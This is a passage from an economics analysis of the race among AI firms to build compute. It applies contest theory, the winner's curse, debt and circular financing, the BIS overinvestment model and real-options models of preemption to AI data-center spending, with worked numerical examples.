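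That link is much weaker for firms competing for profit. A firm could win most of the market for AI coding tools, for example, without giving anyone a reason to bomb its data centers. Its shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, however much harm its products do to others. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore gives little reason to think the spending race is an assurance game. A better reason would be commercial, such as customers' reluctance to depend on a single supplier.

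### Deadlock, when demand repays the building

All these games assume that the players would be better off if none of them raced. In a *deadlock*, by contrast, each firm prefers to build regardless of what the other does, and both prefer mutual building to mutual holding. They therefore have no reason to seek an agreement to limit spending.

The two-firm example can become a deadlock if building also brings in new customers, instead of only moving them from one firm to the other. Suppose each firm that builds earns an extra *d* from customers whom nobody could otherwise have served. If *d* is 50 and *p* is 0.5, each firm gets 110 if both build and 100 if both hold. If only one builds, it gets 140 and the other gets 50. Building is now the dominant strategy at any value of *p*, and both firms end up better off than if both had held.

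New demand that covers only part of the cost of building makes a race that lowers the firms' joint profit more likely. If *d* is 20, new demand covers half the cost, and the prisoner's dilemma begins at a *p* of 1/3 instead of 2/3. If *d* is above 40, the race no longer lowers joint profit.

RAND's model also produces deadlock if *c* is negative. Abraham and colleagues dismiss that case as implausible because it would mean that uncontrolled AGI was good for both countries. For compute, a negative *c* is quite ordinary, since it would mean that data centers earn more than they cost.

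Some models of AI races combine a deadlock with a risk of disaster. In a game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from Domingos and Han, two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Each earns 1.0 in a round if both are safe and 2.0 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6. Being unsafe therefore adds 1.4 whatever the other company does, and both earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Unsafe development also moves a company faster toward a final prize, but it brings a growing risk of a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned in the race. The choice in this game is about safety, but it shows that fast development need not be a prisoner's dilemma even when the risks are ignored.

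Alphabet's executives describe something close to a deadlock. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed an 82% rise in cloud revenue to strong demand for AI infrastructure and services. Growth reached 103% in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Porat said in October that Alphabet was still short of capacity and that it was illogical to think a firm could have such strong demand and earn no return. Andy Jassy of Amazon similarly said in April that customers' commitments made the spending predictable and that Amazon was not investing "on a hunch".

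A shortage of compute doesn't prove that building more is profitable, because a firm that priced compute too low would also run short. Lake reports that Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled in the second quarter, to $8.8 billion. This makes underpricing a less likely explanation for the shortage. But operating profit mostly reflects equipment already in service, and the current spending won't be tested until the data centers now under construction open. In the same quarter, Alphabet's free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was −$5.9 billion, negative for the first time since the company went public.

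It is also hard to infer a deadlock from one firm's sales. Customers may come to Google because a rival has run out of capacity, in which case some of Google's return on building is the rival's loss. Several cloud companies are growing at the same time, which suggests that much of the demand is new. Even so, a firm can be right about its own demand while the industry builds too much. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September 2026 that the company would use all its planned compute very profitably, but that the world's building plans worried him.

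Analysts disagree about whether the demand will last. The bank UBS expects some delayed projects and mergers among smaller cloud companies rather than a general collapse. It would start to doubt the boom if AI labs' revenue growth slowed sharply, if cloud companies' data centers became less busy, or if cheaper AI failed to attract enough extra use to fill the new capacity. Shontell (2026) reports in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* that Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks the most likely long-term outcome is massive capital destruction in the United States. Wood expects cheap Chinese open models to turn AI models into a commodity, which would undermine the return on American spending.

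Firms could suffer heavy losses of this kind without having been in a prisoner's dilemma. If AI models became a commodity, no lab could take most of the profit by outspending the others. In the two-firm example without new demand, a firm that foresaw this would hold, so the firms that had built would have misjudged the market. In a prisoner's dilemma, the firms judge the market correctly and build even though they know they would all earn more by holding.

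## How much do firms overspend when a few winners take most of the market?

If only the leaders will make money, how much a firm should spend on building depends on how much each extra dollar improves its chance of being one of them. Contest theory expresses this relationship as a formula, which can be used to calculate what a race costs the firms in it.

### When spending buys a chance of winning

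Several firms compete for one prize worth *V*. Each spends an amount *x* that it cannot get back, whether it wins or loses. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, firm *i* wins with probability

*s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ^*r* / (*x*₁^*r* + *x*₂^*r* + … + *x*ₙ^*r*)

where *n* is the number of firms. The exponent *r* (no longer the discount rate) sets the contest's decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in spending raises a firm's chance of winning. If *r* is 1, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win. If *r* is 2, it is four times as likely, and if *r* is 0, spending makes no difference. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the term "rich-rewarding" for contests in which the exponent is at least 1, and "poor-rewarding" for those in which it is lower.

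A firm's expected payoff is *sV* − *x*, so it should keep spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to *sV*. An extra dollar raises *s* by *r* × *s*(1 − *s*) / *x*, and the firm therefore stops where

*r* × *s*(1 − *s*) × *V* / *x* = 1

If the firms are identical and all spend the same, each has a chance of 1/*n*. Substituting that for *s* gives the equilibrium:

*x* = *r*(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

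In an invented example, three firms compete for a prize of $900 billion and *r* is 1. Each firm spends 2 × 900 / 9 = $200 billion, for a total of $600 billion. The winner makes $700 billion after its costs and the other two lose $200 billion each, so each firm's expected profit is $100 billion.

The firms would all be better off if each spent less. At $20 billion each, every firm would still have one chance in three of winning, and its expected profit would be $280 billion. But at that level, another $1 billion would raise a firm's chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points, which is worth $10 billion. Each firm therefore spends more, until at $200 billion another $1 billion of spending adds only $1 billion to its expected winnings.

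The table shows the same three firms at different levels of decisiveness. The second column gives a firm's chance of winning if it spends twice as much as each of its two rivals.

| *r* | Chance if it spends double | Each spends in equilibrium, $ billions | Total, $ billions | Expected profit of each, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 600 | 100 |
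| 1.5 | 59% | 300 | 900 | 0 |

At 1.5, the firms together spend as much as the prize is worth, even though a firm that doubled its spending would still lose about two times in five. Competition can therefore wipe out the firms' combined expected profit even when luck and talent still strongly affect who wins.

When *r* is above 1.5, three identical firms can't all spend what the formula gives, because each would expect a loss and would rather stay out. If *r* is 1.8, two firms can spend $405 billion each and expect a profit of $45 billion, while a third would expect to lose money however much it spent. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a contest model of AI research. They expect the field to stay small if the winner takes everything, because only the most competitive teams would take part. They also find that teams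 invest more when they can win an intermediate prize before the final one. For AI labs, revenue from today's models could be such a prize.

When more firms compete, each spends less but total spending rises. With *r* at 1, two firms spend $225 billion each, or $450 billion in total, while ten firms spend $81 billion each, or $810 billion in total.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI. Meta and xAI had difficulty keeping up with the leading labs despite having almost unlimited money, which suggests that *r* isn't very high. The leaders also change often. The OECD reports that models stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months.

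However, a short lead reduces spending if rivals compete the profit away, but not if they only take turns earning it. Suppose the three firms compete for $100 billion every year for nine years, instead of once for $900 billion. With *r* at 1, and ignoring discounting, each firm spends about $22 billion a year, and the total over nine years is again $600 billion. If one data center could be used in all nine contests, each firm would spend $200 billion on it at the start.

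### When the highest spender is sure to win

As *r* rises without limit, the Tullock contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender is certain to win and the others still pay. No fixed level of spending is an equilibrium in such an auction. If all three firms spent $200 billion, any of them could spend $201 billion and guarantee itself $900 billion. The others would respond by spending more, until a firm that expected to lose would do better by spending nothing. But if its rivals spend nothing, a firm can win with very little, and the bidding starts again.

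In equilibrium, each firm chooses its budget at random, so that its rivals can't reliably outbid it. With three firms, the probability that a firm spends less than $*x* billion is √(*x*/900). Each firm has a 10% chance of spending under $9 billion and a 10% chance of spending over $729 billion. Each spends $300 billion on average, so the three together spend an average of $900 billion, the full value of the prize. In almost half of cases, they spend more than the prize is worth.

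Boards don't set their budgets at random, but a board may be almost as uncertain about its rivals' budgets as if those were random. In a very decisive contest, identical firms can spend very different amounts without any of them having miscalculated.

The auction is an extreme case that doesn't fit AI labs well. *Search Contests* (2026) studies firms that pay for repeated tries at a better design, with a fixed prize for the best one. Such firms can spend the full value of the prize without randomizing how much they spend. But when AI labs tune the architecture of their models, the prize isn't fixed, because a lab's earnings also depend on how good its own design is. Labs can also profit without coming first, which gives them less reason to spend the full value of the prize on winning.

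### A prize that may never arrive

So far, the firms have known that the prize is worth $900 billion. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance of a prize worth $3 trillion and a 70% chance of no prize. The expected prize is still $900 billion, so three risk-neutral firms, which care only about their average payoff, would each spend $200 billion as before.

In 70% of cases, all three firms lose everything they spent, $600 billion in total. In the other 30%, one firm makes $2.8 trillion and the others lose $200 billion each. Each firm therefore has a 90% chance of losing its money, but spending it is still a sensible bet. The firms may have judged the odds correctly even if AI profits fail to appear and they have to write off their investments. A $3 trillion prize wouldn't show that the race was worth its cost to the firms, since they could have held the same contest for less.

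*Risk aversion* usually lowers spending. Suppose each firm has $1 trillion and values money logarithmically, so losing a given percentage of its wealth always reduces its utility by the same amount. With *r* at 1, each firm would spend about $164 billion competing for a prize known to be worth $900 billion, but only about $96 billion if the prize had a 30% chance of being worth $3 trillion and was otherwise worth nothing. Uncertainty about the prize's value therefore cuts their spending by about two-fifths, whereas risk-neutral firms would spend the same in both cases.

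If a firm that loses the race would also lose its existing business, its spending is partly insurance, and a cautious firm may spend more than a risk-neutral one. This may partly explain why Pichai and Zuckerberg worry more about underinvesting than Amodei does.

### Why the most optimistic firm spends the most

Firms also disagree about what the prize is worth. If AI turns out to be very profitable, it will be profitable for whichever firm leads, so the firms are all estimating roughly the same quantity from different evidence. The firm with the highest estimate will tend to spend the most, so the most likely winner is also the firm most likely to have overestimated. This is the *winner's curse*, best known from auctions where nobody is sure what the object is worth.

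In an invented example, the prize is worth $900 billion, and each of three firms estimates its value with an error of up to $300 billion in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is on average $150 billion too high. If each firm spends two-ninths of its own estimate, the share given by the Tullock formula when *r* is 1, the most optimistic firm spends about $233 billion on average and the least optimistic about $167 billion.

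A careful firm can correct for this by asking what it would believe if it learned that its estimate was the highest. The more rivals it has, the larger the correction should be. With ten firms, the highest estimate is on average $245 billion too high. In an ordinary auction, a firm that doesn't make this correction overpays only if it wins, but in a contest it overspends even if it loses.

The winner's curse makes the largest budget poor evidence of what the prize is worth, but it doesn't by itself mean that the industry spends too much. In the three-firm example, the errors cancel out on average and total spending is still $600 billion. Total spending rises if investors give the most money to the firms with the most optimistic forecasts, because the high estimates then have more weight than the low ones.

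### Spending borrowed money

A firm's owners can't lose more than they put in, so if the firm borrows and fails, its lenders bear part of the loss. Suppose the three firms competing for a 30% chance of $3 trillion each borrow half of what they spend, interest-free, and repay the loan only if they win the prize. Each then spends about $343 billion instead of $200 billion. Together they spend just over $1 trillion, more than the expected prize of $900 billion. Each firm's owners still expect a profit of about $111 billion, because its lenders expect to lose about $154 billion.

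Lenders who understood the bet would not offer those terms. They have a 10% chance of being repaid, so they would demand a promise of ten times what they lent. If they could see how much each firm planned to spend and charged accordingly, the owners would again bear the full expected cost and cut spending back to $200 billion. Debt therefore raises spending in this example only if lenders underestimate the risk, can't see it, or expect someone else to cover the loss.

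This fits some AI borrowers better than others. Alphabet's lenders can expect repayment from its advertising profits even if its AI investments fail, so its shareholders bear most of the risk. A company that owns a single data center, or a small cloud company with a few large customers, has much less to repay its lenders with. Guarantees such as the $98.5 billion that Alphabet has given move the risk back to the guarantor, but they also give lenders less reason to examine the project.

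Borrowing grew quickly during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted that firms would fund less of their investment from operating cash and more with debt. The paper, written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an umbrella group for the world's central banks, judged the risks to financial stability moderate. By October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), also written for the BIS, described a rising share of long-term debt and complex arrangements that keep obligations off the firms' balance sheets.

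The Bank of England gave a stronger warning on November 26. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank expected the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. It said the wider AI sector's borrowing exceeded that of most governments, including Britain's. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others.

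Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reported an estimate that the large cloud companies' financial exposure had passed $4 trillion. Some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had become choosier about data center deals, as one would expect if lenders were starting to charge for the risk. There was little sign of contagion so far. Reuters reported that major share indices had fallen around 4–6% over three months, with limited effects on other markets.

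### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in its own customer. A chipmaker might put $10 billion into an AI lab, which then uses the money to buy $10 billion of chips. The cash returns to the chipmaker, which records $10 billion of sales and owns part of the lab. If the chips cost, say, $4 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect paid $4 billion for a stake priced at $10 billion. It may therefore be willing to fund a lab that an outside investor would turn down, and the lab can spend more on compute than it could otherwise have raised.

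The drawback is that the chipmaker's risks all depend on the same customer. If the lab fails, the chipmaker's stake becomes worthless and the lab's orders stop at the same time.

*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such ties are. Between 2021 and 2025, 55.2% of the investment AI firms received, by value, came from other AI firms. Of the deals in which one AI firm invested in another, 16.1% were between firms that also had a supplier relationship, but these made up 46.4% of the value. The largest deals are thus much more likely to be circular than the small ones.

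Firms can have good reasons for circular deals. Frost and colleagues point out that these deals help firms secure scarce inputs and are a response to one side knowing more than the other. A supplier that sees a lab's orders and technical plans may be better placed than a bank to judge whether the lab will succeed. But the deals make it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the demand for chips would exist without the suppliers' money.

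### The BIS model of the AI race

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper from July, combines a contest with debt and circular financing. Firms compete over time for a few dominant positions. Their investment advances the technology for the whole industry, but most of the reward goes to the winners. Each firm therefore invests partly to create value and partly to take it from rivals, and the second motive leads the industry to invest more than the technology's return to society justifies.

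Firms spend less when the market has a few winners instead of one, but they still compete. Rungcharoenkitkul cites a 1996 paper by Derek Clark and Christian Riis on contests with several winners. They select a first winner by the Tullock formula, then a second from the remaining firms, and so on. If two of the three firms in the invented example each win $450 billion, and *r* is 1, each firm spends $125 billion instead of $200 billion. The total falls from $600 billion to $375 billion, which is still a large part of the $900 billion prize.

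Firms in the BIS model can also gain a *head start* by committing money early, which they do using debt and circular financing. This makes a bust more likely, because the firms have larger obligations to meet if revenue disappoints. Rungcharoenkitkul, quoted in The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*, argues that the competition that causes the overbuilding also "selects the fragile financing".

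The bust works through *fire sales*, in which firms short of cash sell their assets for much less than they would normally be worth. AI chips have few buyers outside the industry, so many sales at once can lower their price sharply. Suppose that two firms each own chips that cost $100 billion, and that one owes $50 billion and the other $80 billion. If a third firm's distress sale lowers the value of each firm's chips to $60 billion, the first firm could still repay its debt by selling its chips, but the second could not. If the second firm's lenders then seize its chips and sell them, the value of the first firm's chips may fall below $50 billion, leaving it unable to repay its debt by selling. Rungcharoenkitkul also finds that the losses grow with debt. The failure of one firm can also spread through stakes and contracts between firms, especially if a few firms are at the center of the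 network.

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which the paper describes as conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount. When demand is less elastic, meaning that a price cut raises sales by less, they invest around three times the efficient amount.

A simpler model than Rungcharoenkitkul's shows why elasticity matters. Suppose that three firms divide the industry's revenue in proportion to their spending, and that revenue grows with total compute *K* as *K*^*β*. When demand is less elastic, *β* is lower, because firms must cut prices further to sell the extra compute. A single owner of the industry would stop building when another dollar of compute added only a dollar to total revenue. Three competing firms go on for longer, because each also counts the revenue that it takes from the others. The ratio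 of what they build to what the single owner would build is

[(2 + *β*) / (3*β*)]^(1 / (1 − *β*))

If *β* is 0.8, doubling the industry's compute raises its revenue by 74%, and the firms build 2.2 times as much as the single owner would. If *β* is 0.5, doubling compute raises revenue by 41%, and they build 2.8 times as much. At 0.3, the figures are 23% and 3.8 times. As demand becomes less elastic, extra compute adds less to the industry's revenue, but a firm can still gain by taking revenue from the others. These ratios aren't comparable with Rungcharoenkitkul's, because the benchmark here is the firms' joint profit, not society's interest.

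The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses Rungcharoenkitkul's contest model to compare two scenarios for investment between 2025 and 2030. In the first, AI earns its full expected revenue. In the second, its productivity is half as high and part of the financing unravels. As total commitments rise from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion, the industry's surplus (revenue minus capex and debt service) shrinks, and it can become negative in the second scenario. On current guidance and estimates, the five largest spenders alone will spend about $2.3 trillion from 2025 through 2027.

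More building also raises the productivity that AI must achieve for the boom to last, so Rungcharoenkitkul expects a larger boom to be likelier to disappoint and more damaging if it does. Unlike in the three-firm example, where the chance of no prize was 70% however much the firms spent, firms in the BIS model worsen their own odds by building more.

The best available estimate of how much the race adds to spending is 1.5, but it depends heavily on assuming that a few firms will take most of the reward. Company accounts and deal announcements show what firms spend and owe, but not how they will eventually divide the profit. If several firms keep sharing the market, they have less reason to race than in the model, and they overinvest less. But firms invest based on what they expect, so they may race for a monopoly that none of them ever gets.

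### Waste for the firms and waste for society

Overinvestment can be measured against the amount of spending that would maximize the firms' joint profit or the amount that would be best for society, including the firms' customers. Spending can exceed the first amount and still fall short of the second.

In the simple model with three firms and *β* = 0.5, the firms build 2.8 times as much compute as would maximize their joint profit, but only about 69% of what would be best for society. Society benefits from more compute until the last dollar spent on it is worth only a dollar to the customer who uses it. The firms stop when that dollar is still worth $1.20, because building more would lower the price of everything else they sell. Competition therefore lowers their joint profit but partly corrects large sellers' tendency to restrict supply.

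This result depends on customers using all the compute. It can reverse if three labs spend heavily on training nearly identical models and customers want only one of them, or if the race ends in a financial crisis that harms people outside the industry. Rungcharoenkitkul uses society's benchmark and still finds overinvestment. The surplus in the BIS annual report is narrower because it includes the industry's revenue but not the value customers get beyond the price they pay. A negative surplus by this measure would mean the industry had lost money, but society might not have.

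Customers can gain more from a glut than firms lose. Suppose that the industry spends $300 billion more on compute than would maximize its profit, and has to cut prices to fill the extra capacity. Existing customers save $250 billion. The lower prices also attract new uses that are worth $350 billion to customers, who pay $150 billion for them. The firms are $400 billion worse off and customers are $450 billion better off, so society gains $50 billion. If the new uses are worth only $100 billion and bring in $50 billion, the firms lose $500 billion, customers gain $300 billion, and society loses $200 billion. The firms' losses are similar in these two hypothetical cases, so investors' losses alone are a poor guide to whether the spending was wasteful for society.

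The harm from overspending also depends on how firms finance it. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that bubbles around new technologies can bring benefits if they are financed by equity instead of debt. Shareholders may then lose a lot, but policymakers have little reason to worry unless AI investment comes to rely on bank credit or encourages excessive risk-taking elsewhere. That argument is less reassuring now that the large cloud companies no longer pay for their data centers mainly out of their own cash.

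Customers can benefit from a glut only while the equipment is still useful. Railways and fiber-optic cables served people for decades after their first investors lost their money, but a commentary on interest.co.nz argues that AI investment leaves no comparably durable assets. This is true of the chips, which may be obsolete within a few years, but less true of the buildings and power connections. If demand arrived ten years late, many of the buildings would still be standing, but the servers that take up most of Alphabet's infrastructure spending would be of little use.

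## Why build now instead of waiting to learn more?

Nobody knows what AI compute will earn, and a firm that builds too much of it can't easily get its money back. Economic theory ordinarily favors delay under these conditions. A firm that waits a year can see how demand develops and then build, scale down or drop the plan. The gain from keeping that choice open is called the *option value of waiting*. AI firms are instead doubling their spending within a year. They may lose more by waiting than they would gain from what they learn, because a rival could move first or because compute ordered late would arrive too late to meet demand.

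### How much profit should a firm hold out for?

Managers commonly approve a project if its net present value is positive, meaning that its expected earnings, discounted to today, exceed its cost. That rule assumes the firm must decide now or never. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out what changes if it can wait in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), and a 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the result standard. A firm without rivals should invest only once the project is worth at least β/(β − 1) times its cost, where

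β = ½ − μ/σ² + √[(½ − μ/σ²)² + 2*r*/σ²]

Here *r* is again the discount rate, μ is the expected yearly growth in the project's value, and σ is the value's volatility. This β is unrelated to the one in the previous section. A volatility of 20% means that in about two years out of three, the value ends the year within roughly 20% of what the firm expected.

β measures how much a firm loses by waiting for a higher project value before it builds. If the firm raises its target value by 1%, the present value of each dollar of profit falls by about β%, because the firm will reach the target later or perhaps never. Suppose a data center costs 100 and β is 2.16. At a target of 150, the profit is 50, and raising the target by 1% raises the profit by 3%. That is more than the 2.16% lost by waiting, so the firm should wait for a higher value. At a target of 186, raising the target by 1% adds only 2.16%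 to the profit, which just offsets the loss, so the firm should build at that value.

When the value is more volatile, it might reach a high target sooner, so the firm loses less by waiting and should require a higher value before it builds. The table is based on a 5% discount rate and no expected growth.

| Volatility | β | Value needed to build, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.70 | 1.37 |
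| 20% | 2.16 | 1.86 |
| 40% | 1.44 | 3.30 |
| 60% | 1.23 | 5.42 |

McDonald and Siegel found in simulations that, under ordinary assumptions, it can be right to delay an investment until its benefits are twice its cost. AI profits are widely seen as unusually uncertain, so a firm without rivals should wait for a much higher ratio.

### What a rival does to the value of waiting

An invented example shows how competition can overturn this advice. Building costs 100, now or next year. Next year, the firm will learn whether the finished asset is worth 240 or nothing, with equal probability. If it builds now, its expected profit is 120 − 100 = 20. If it waits, it builds only after good news, so its expected profit is half of 140, or 70. The extra 50 is the option value, and it comes entirely from avoiding a loss of 100 half the time, since the firm makes 140 after good news either way.

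Now suppose a rival takes the opportunity with probability *q* while the firm waits. Waiting is then worth 70(1 − *q*), and building now is better once *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. The table shows different spreads of outcomes, all with an average value of 120.

| Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected profit, building now | Expected profit, waiting, no rival | Build now if *q* is above |
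|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 160 | 75% | 20 | 45 | 0.56 |
| 240 | 50% | 20 | 70 | 0.71 |
| 480 | 25% | 20 | 95 | 0.79 |
| 1,200 | 10% | 20 | 110 | 0.82 |

More uncertainty still makes waiting more valuable, but never worth more than the asset's average value of 120. The threshold for *q* therefore never passes 5/6, however wide the spread. This means a strong enough threat of *preemption*, in which a rival invests early to take the advantage first, outweighs any amount of uncertainty.

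The thresholds are high because they rest on the assumption that a firm gives up its chance to learn. They fall if building now also earns money in the first year. In the 240 case, first-year earnings of 20 lower the threshold from 0.71 to 0.43, and with earnings above 50 the firm should build even without a rival. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the value of having compute earlier a "speed premium", and uses the market rent for Nvidia's H100 chips, $2.40 an hour, as a lower bound for it. At that price, a chip in constant use earns about $21,000 a year before running costs, so delaying a data center with 100,000 of them by a year loses about $2.1 billion in rent.

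A rival's head start may also reduce the value of the firm's asset instead of eliminating it. In the 240 case, the firm should then build now only if waiting would reduce that value by more than about 42%. A loss that large is plausible if the firm loses its only site with enough power, but less plausible if it only signs up customers a year late, since business customers can change AI supplier quite easily.

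### When both firms are deciding

*Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of these models, points out that treating the rival as a random event doesn't explain why the rival invests. The rival has its own reasons to wait, and they may be the same as the firm's.

Suppose that two firms want the same site in the two-date example, and that a coin toss decides who gets it if both apply at once. The loser pays nothing. If both apply now, each expects 10. If both wait, each expects 35, half of 70. If only one applies now, it gets 20 and the other gets nothing. This is an assurance game, in which a firm should wait if it expects the other to wait, but apply now if it thinks the chance of the other applying now is above 60%. With the wider spread of 480 or nothing, that threshold rises to 73%.

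When success is more than 80% likely but not certain, the firms learn too little by waiting. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by applying now whatever the other does, although both would gain if they both waited. Uncertainty can help rivals hold back, because it gives each its own reason to delay.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analyzed such timing games without uncertainty about demand. They showed that with two firms, the threat of preemption makes leading and following equally profitable. If the first to invest did better, the other firm would move a little earlier to take the lead, and each would keep moving earlier until going first was no better than going second. They also found that this equality doesn't hold in general with more than two firms, and that two firms can both adopt late,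 at the date that is best for them jointly, if preemption gains a firm little.

*Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) added uncertain demand. In one of its cases, the first firm to invest earns the full income from the market until the second invests. After that, the first earns 75% of what a sole investor would and the second earns 50%. With a cost of 100 and a discount rate of 5%, a sole investor breaks even if it earns 5 a year. The table gives the yearly income at which each firm would invest, calculated from the paper's formulas with no expected growth.

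| Volatility | Firm without a rival | First of two rivals | Second of two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.3 | 5.7 | 18.6 |
| 40% | 16.5 | 7.2 | 33.0 |
| 60% | 27.1 | 8.9 | 54.2 |

At a volatility of 60%, a firm without a rival would wait until income exceeded five times the break-even level, but the first of two rivals invests at less than twice break-even. The first firm's threshold never rises above 20 in this case, however uncertain demand becomes. Only the second firm keeps the full value of waiting, because no one is left to preempt it. These results depend most on the gap between the two firms' income after both have invested. If the first firm had no lasting advantage, its threshold would rise without limit as uncertainty grew.

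The small gaps between the leading labs cast doubt on whether AI leaders keep a first-mover advantage. Followers can also have an advantage, since chips improve quickly and a late builder buys better ones. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) found that firms delay significantly when investing second costs less, because each hopes the other will go first. AI firms' budgets show little sign of this hesitation, which suggests that they expect to lose more by moving late than by buying older chips.

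### When rivals wait for each other

Two rivals can also end up waiting longer than a firm with no rival. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms that can each start a research project aimed at the same patent. A project may succeed at any time, and the patent's value rises and falls in the meantime. Once one firm starts, its rival has less reason to wait, because the patent may soon be gone. Starting first therefore gives a firm a head start but also makes its rival start sooner. If the second effect is strong enough, neither firm wants to start first. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the race until one breaks away and the sprint begins.

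The following thresholds come from Weeds's formulas with invented values. Each project costs 100 and would succeed after five years on average, the discount rate is 5%, and the patent's value has a volatility of 50%.

| Who decides | First project starts when the patent is worth | Second project starts when it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with one project | 533 | – |
| Two rivals, racing | 173 | 450 |
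| Two rivals, both holding back | 960 | 960 |
| One owner of both projects | 550 | 2,250 |

Firms that race start much earlier than would maximize their joint profit. Firms that hold back start their first project too late, because neither can begin without prompting the other to start too. A single owner could begin with one project and add the second only if the patent became extremely valuable. Both firms still prefer holding back to racing. But racing is also an equilibrium, so holding back works only while each firm believes the other will do the same. If the volatility in this example is 20% instead of 50%, a firm gains by starting first even if it trusts its rival to hold back.

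AI firms invest repeatedly, whereas each firm in Weeds's model invests only once. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that can add capacity several times in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both to invest together at the socially optimal date. This result makes it hard to argue that uncertain AI demand must lead to a premature race. But it applies to two firms that compete on price, and AI firms had already abandoned any such joint timing by 2024, when their capex rose by half.

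Each new competitor usually makes waiting less valuable because it takes part of the profit that a waiting firm hopes to earn. In a crowded market, firms build when they expect to do little better than break even.

Competition can set off a building boom even when demand is falling. In an invented example, two cloud companies each earn 12 a year from an older data center. Replacing it costs 7 a year. If only one company replaced its data center, it would earn 18, or 11 after that cost, so neither does. Then demand weakens. Customers leave the oldest chips first, so income from each old data center falls to 9, while a company that alone had a new one would still earn 17, or 10 after the cost. One company now rebuilds. That cuts its rival's income to 3, and the rival rebuilds too because with two new data centers each company would earn 13, or 6 after the cost. Both companies end up earning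 6 instead of 9, though neither has made a mistake.

### When uncertainty is a reason to invest early

Uncertainty can make a small early investment more attractive if the investment lets the firm gain more from a good outcome. Mason and Weeds describe a 1998 model by Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti in which only one firm can make such an investment. The investment lowers that firm's later costs, so its rival produces less or stays out of the market. Greater uncertainty about demand can then increase early investment. Firms may also build capacity specifically to deter rivals, which is a separate motive.

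In the two-date example, suppose a firm can spend 30 now on land and a power connection to secure all of next year's opportunity instead of half. If the finished asset is certain to be worth 120, the opportunity is worth 20, so securing the other half gains only 10, less than the 30 it costs. If the asset will be worth either 240 or nothing, the opportunity is worth 70, and securing the other half gains 35. Uncertainty therefore makes it worthwhile to spend 30 now, even though it also makes it unwise to spend the full 100.

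Construction delays can be a reason to build now even without a rival. Suppose a data center costs 100 and demand, which has an even chance of being good, becomes known in a year. If demand is good, the finished center earns 120 a year for two years before it is obsolete. Otherwise it earns nothing. If building takes a year, a firm that orders now expects a profit of 20. A firm that waits builds only if demand is good, but it opens a year late and earns only 120, so it expects half of 20, or 10. If building were instant, the firm that waited could still earn the full 240 and would expect 70, which is 50 more than if it had built at once.

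Ordering early is even more attractive if the firm can cancel. Suppose it pays 40 with the order and 60 on delivery, and can refuse delivery after bad news. If the asset will be worth either 240 or nothing, ordering now is worth 50 and waiting is worth 10. If the asset were certain to be worth 120, ordering now would be worth 20 and waiting would be worth zero. Uncertainty therefore doubles the advantage of ordering now, from 20 to 40. If the asset will be worth either 480 or nothing, with the average still 120, the advantage falls to 30 because the possible gain is large enough to justify even a late start.

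Full models of construction delay also give a mixed answer. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) reworks a 1996 model by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange. More uncertainty discourages investment if construction is quick, but if it is slow, according to the working paper, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, the profit level at which firms invest rises with uncertainty at first and then falls. Longer delays widen the range in which more uncertainty speeds up investment. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that if the delay is long enough and the firm doesn't discount the future, it should build as much, and as early, as it would if it knew what was coming.

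*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that American manufacturing firms invested less when they faced more uncertainty, which supports the usual prediction that uncertainty makes firms wait. It found no sign that the chance of unusually high returns on capital increased investment. But most manufacturers aren't racing for a market that one or two firms might dominate, so AI firms could be an exception.

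### An AI lab has to order before it knows its revenue

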